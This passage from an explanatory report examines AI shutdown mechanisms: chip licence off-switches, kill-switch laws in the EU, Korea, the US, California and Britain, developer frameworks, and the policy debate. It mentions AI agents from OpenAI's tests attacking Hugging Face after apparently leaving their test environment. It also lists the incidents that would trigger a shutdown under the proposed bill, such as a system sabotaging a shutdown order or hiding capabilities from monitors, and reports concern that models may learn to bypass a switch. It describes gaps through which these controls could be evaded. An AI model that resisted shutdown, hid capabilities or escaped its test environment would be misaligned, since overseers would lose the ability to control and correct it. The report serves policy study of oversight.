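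But they would all depend on the same authoriser. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, every chip would eventually stop for good. A thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences and make the switch useless. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys.

The switch would also be slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network fault doesn't stop legitimate work. With weekly licences, a chip that had just received one could run for another week after the authoriser decided to stop it. Because each licence allows a set number of operations, a chip running at half its expected rate could run for twice as long. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only three days. This kind of off-switch suits stolen chips, or a model that a government wants to keep off for months.

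Petrie mainly aims to prevent unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips. The design could do that even if a skilled attacker unlocked a few chips at great expense. But eight chips are enough to run Kimi K3, so a design that protects a large computing cluster may not stop one dangerous model.

Requesting a licence from an air-gapped site means sending out about 10 kilobytes of data, which the operator of a classified system may regard as a possible leak. Staff could carry the data out on a storage device, but someone would have to check it each time.

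Chips already in use contain none of these circuits. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed a quicker version that would put the licence check in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Existing chips with common security features might support it within a year, and public documents suggested that the H100 had those features. But the manufacturer would have to write the update, and somebody would have to install it. An owner who wanted to avoid shutdown could refuse to install it, especially if the chip was offline.

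New hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. Older chips would gradually make up a smaller share of total computing power. Petrie's 2025 paper cites Emberson and Owen's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would provide about 4% of the total after four years, which could still be enough to run a great many copies of a model.

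The basic design of the switch would also stop everything on the chip, though Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular model weights. Ansari describes a variant that would instead slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. That might let the owner save work in progress, but it would be no safer for a system that has to respond quickly, such as one controlling a vehicle.

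Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political. A country that bought chips with a remote off switch would give a foreign authority the power to stop computers in its hospitals, banks and army. Michael had the same fear about Anthropic, but these chips would actually contain such a switch.

Governments could share the authority, but the number of signatures required would greatly affect the risk of accidental stops and the ease of deliberate ones. Suppose five governments had to sign every licence, and each independently had a 1% chance of failing to sign in time. The chips would lose their licences by accident about 5% of the time, and any one government could deliberately stop them all. If three of the five signatures were enough, accidental stops would fall to about one in 100,000, but a deliberate stop would need three governments to agree.

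## Laws, company policies and disclosures: what they require and what they reveal

A shutdown that depends on several companies or governments works only if each one is required to act or chooses to. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

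The proportion depends partly on how he counted. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires the operator to end a conversation. Counting them as one law would make the proportion seven out of 28. He also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so his total excludes the powers California used to suspend Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. Governments can also use general powers, as the United States did in June when it used export controls against Fable 5.

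Only three of the seven laws provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU AI Act, one of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires companies to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension. The Chinese rules mainly concern illegal content and let regulators suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct it.

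### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers to build high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. For example, it doesn't settle whether a hiring system is in one if an employer stops it halfway through a batch of applications, when some candidates may already have rejections and nobody has read the remaining applications.

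The deployer's staff control the stop button, and no public authority can order them to press it. A deployer must suspend its own use of the system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the provider's instructions, but this does not stop the system anywhere else. The parties must notify one another, but according to Perez, nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

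Authorities have slower powers over what companies may sell. They can give a company at most fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. A recall can include disabling systems that deployers already have.

Article 93(1)(c) lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind most chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to order these measures is the closest the Act comes to what the US government did to Fable 5.

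The Act can also move a duty away from the company best able to carry it out. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the legal provider even if the original developer still runs the model. The developer must then give the new provider technical help, but mainly to help it show that the system complies with the Act.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

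Korea gave its government a more direct power in 2020. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the order must comply unless they have good cause not to.

However, the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. An agency could therefore order a company to activate a function that doesn't exist, and its absence might well count as good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share it and none has an organisation dedicated to using it.

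Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds only a power to order a company, after an investigation, to end or correct a violation. It mentions the emergency shutdown once, in a provision on funding research into how to implement that power, which Korea had created more than five years earlier.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill aims to ensure that developers of the most powerful AI systems can slow, suspend or shut them down. Perez reports that the bill went to a subcommittee and had not become law by October.

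The U.S. House of Representatives bill would cover companies that offer an AI system to others through an API or hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

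- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

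The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check, for example by audit or on-site inspection. The company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. For a product with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the maximum fine would be about 15% of revenue. The government could also go to court.

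The bill does not clearly cover either of the summer's two emergencies. The June directive followed a jailbreak, while the bill's incidents mostly concern systems that act against their developers' intentions. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like a loss of control, but it began in OpenAI's tests, and the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". The government could argue that the agents had left the test environment. OpenAI also did not offer customers the research model responsible for most of the attack. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack, but the sponsors' text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

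The $100 million threshold could also miss capable systems. Ansari points out that rules based on training compute don't count what a model gains from extra computing while it runs. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train into a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ if the model can try many times. Training would then cost about a hundredth as much. The bill requires the department to update its definitions every year, which partly addresses this problem.

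### California's order and recommendations

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September revived parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under their control. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

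California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on whether it is feasible to require a kill switch, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. The order itself does not require anyone to build one. This verification is the closest any of these texts comes to the proof tests used in industry. The checks could not start soon, because the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations that want to carry them out.

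*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on 18 November. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that the recommendations would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous. Officials will not have that power unless California changes its law.

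California law sets no firm deadline for stopping a dangerous AI model, but it does set one in a much narrower case. Under the AI Transparency Act, a company that licenses out its AI system must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content. The licensee must then stop using the system.

### What developers promise

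Perez concluded that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not provide for halting a model that is already running. In his reading, Anthropic's July 2026 policy commits the company to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, and Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model from release. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified suitable safeguards.

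In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but kept developing it.

Companies have made some promises outside these frameworks. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers models running in its own tests, and Anthropic has promised rapid measures against the most severe jailbreaks. Neither promise specifies when the company would withdraw a public model.

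Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022 requires teams to describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long each change would take to reach every endpoint. But the requirement to design the system so that people can interrupt it applies only "when possible".

### Deadlines, tests and restarts

Few of these texts set requirements that anyone could measure. For the laws and the developers' frameworks, the answers below follow Perez's account:

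| Text and status | Time limit | Test of the stop | Reliability target | Copies held by others | Rule for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: law, taking effect in stages | Up to 15 working days for some recalls; none for the stop button | Written assessment before sale | None | A recall can cover deployers' systems | None |
| Korea's 2020 act: in force | None | None | None | Agencies can also order users to stop | None |
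| California AI Transparency Act: in force | 96 hours to revoke a licence | None | None | The licensee must stop using the system | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act: bill | None for the stop itself | Audit after an order | None | Only if the holder is a covered company | None |
| California's September order: led to recommendations | None | Proposed, with continuing independent checks | None | Not addressed | None |
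| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks: voluntary | None | None | None | Not addressed | None |

None of these requirements sets a maximum failure rate, whereas safety integrity levels do. The EU requires trading firms to test their kill functions every year. The AI Act does not require a similar test of the stop button, although a faulty high-risk AI system could do at least as much harm as a faulty trading program.

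There are also no rules for restarting a model after a shutdown. Fable 5 returned after agencies approved Anthropic's changes one by one, but no law specified what evidence they should require. Without such a rule, a government could keep a safe model offline too long or let a dangerous one return too early.

Perez also found that no law in force covers the servers, chips or power supply behind an AI system, and none specifies the order in which companies should act. He compares this with the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers worked together voluntarily, and nobody could force any of them to act. He proposes a shutdown plan, agreed before deployment, that would bind every company needed to carry it out.

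### What outsiders can find out

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours. The officials who receive these reports gain no power to stop the model.

The public does not see the reports either. Both states exempt them from public-records laws, and California publishes only an anonymous annual summary. Vietnam's national portal publishes sanctions but not incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act would also keep companies' nonpublic submissions confidential.

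Some secrecy is sensible, since a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. An annual summary could still give the number of shutdowns companies had attempted, how many had worked and how long they took. Incident databases lack that total number of attempts. The shutdown times that Microsoft asks its teams to record would be a good start. Companies could also report on their drills, as Cloudflare did with its April drill.

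### Whether to require kill switches

Supporters of a legal requirement want companies to build and test shutdown controls before an emergency. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, who leads an advocacy group, as saying advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch".

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different preparations for two kinds of emergency. In an accident, such as many agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, automatic circuit breakers could halt the activity and then reset quickly, as they do in stock markets. Governments could introduce these now with fairly little political difficulty. If an AI system deliberately resists control, officials would take progressively stronger steps, first isolating machines, then shutting down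 networks, and finally cutting power. In both cases, responders would have to remove the threat before restoring service, or the danger could resume.

The largest shutdowns could themselves be disasters, because a loss of power can stop medical equipment and interrupt supplies of food and medicine. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends strengthening those supplies in advance. Officials would then be more willing to order a necessary shutdown, and a mistaken one would do less damage.

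Critics fear that governments would abuse the power to shut down AI systems. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down and when this would be justified. Such fears have some basis, since the government that ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 offline had been fighting the company over a contract a few months earlier.

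Supporters of a kill-switch law can answer that officials used export controls against Fable 5 without one, and that a good law would restrain officials. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Perez proposes that each order should give reasons, identify the activity to stop, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the government shows it is still necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for appeals but sets no expiry date for orders. California's recommendation, as Lost Coast Outpost describes it, appears to leave even more to officials' judgement.

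Appeals give limited protection against a wrongful shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to decide, so a mistaken order could stand for a week before the case reached a court. Only the company could ask for reconsideration, even if the shutdown did more harm to a hospital that relied on the model. Narrower orders would reduce this problem, and the bill would have the department consider milder measures, including slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving users to an older version.

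A kill switch could also attract attackers, as industrial safety systems did in the Triton attack. Perez notes that the more people have authority to order a stop, the more people an attacker can impersonate, which is one reason he wants every stop command authenticated. The risk depends on the design. A button that let officials switch off models at several companies would be a very attractive target. A duty to obey a verified written order, which is roughly how Fable 5 went offline, adds much less risk because companies already have the controls to withdraw their models.

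The objection about false confidence is harder to answer. DW points out that the American bill would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, and reports concern that models may learn to bypass a switch. Ansari adds that retraining a model can remove controls built into it. Companies could also meet the formal requirements without knowing whether their shutdown mechanism works, a mistake much like Knight Capital's. The natural remedy is realistic testing by outsiders. California has considered this, but no law in the table requires it.

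In Britain too, members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea in September 2026, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or developers abroad built similar ones.

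Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also thinks one country's switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from AI providers and control of the whole infrastructure, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). As of mid-September, Parliament had not yet voted on the proposal.

The government's reasoning is convincing for open-weight models and attacks launched from abroad, but weaker for systems that run in Britain. An order to disconnect a dangerous AI system in a British hospital or power company could protect people even if the same model kept running in California. The American order in June cut off British users too, and a British order could not have done the same to Americans. If more systems ran on British machines, Britain could stop more of them itself and would be less vulnerable to foreign shutdowns.
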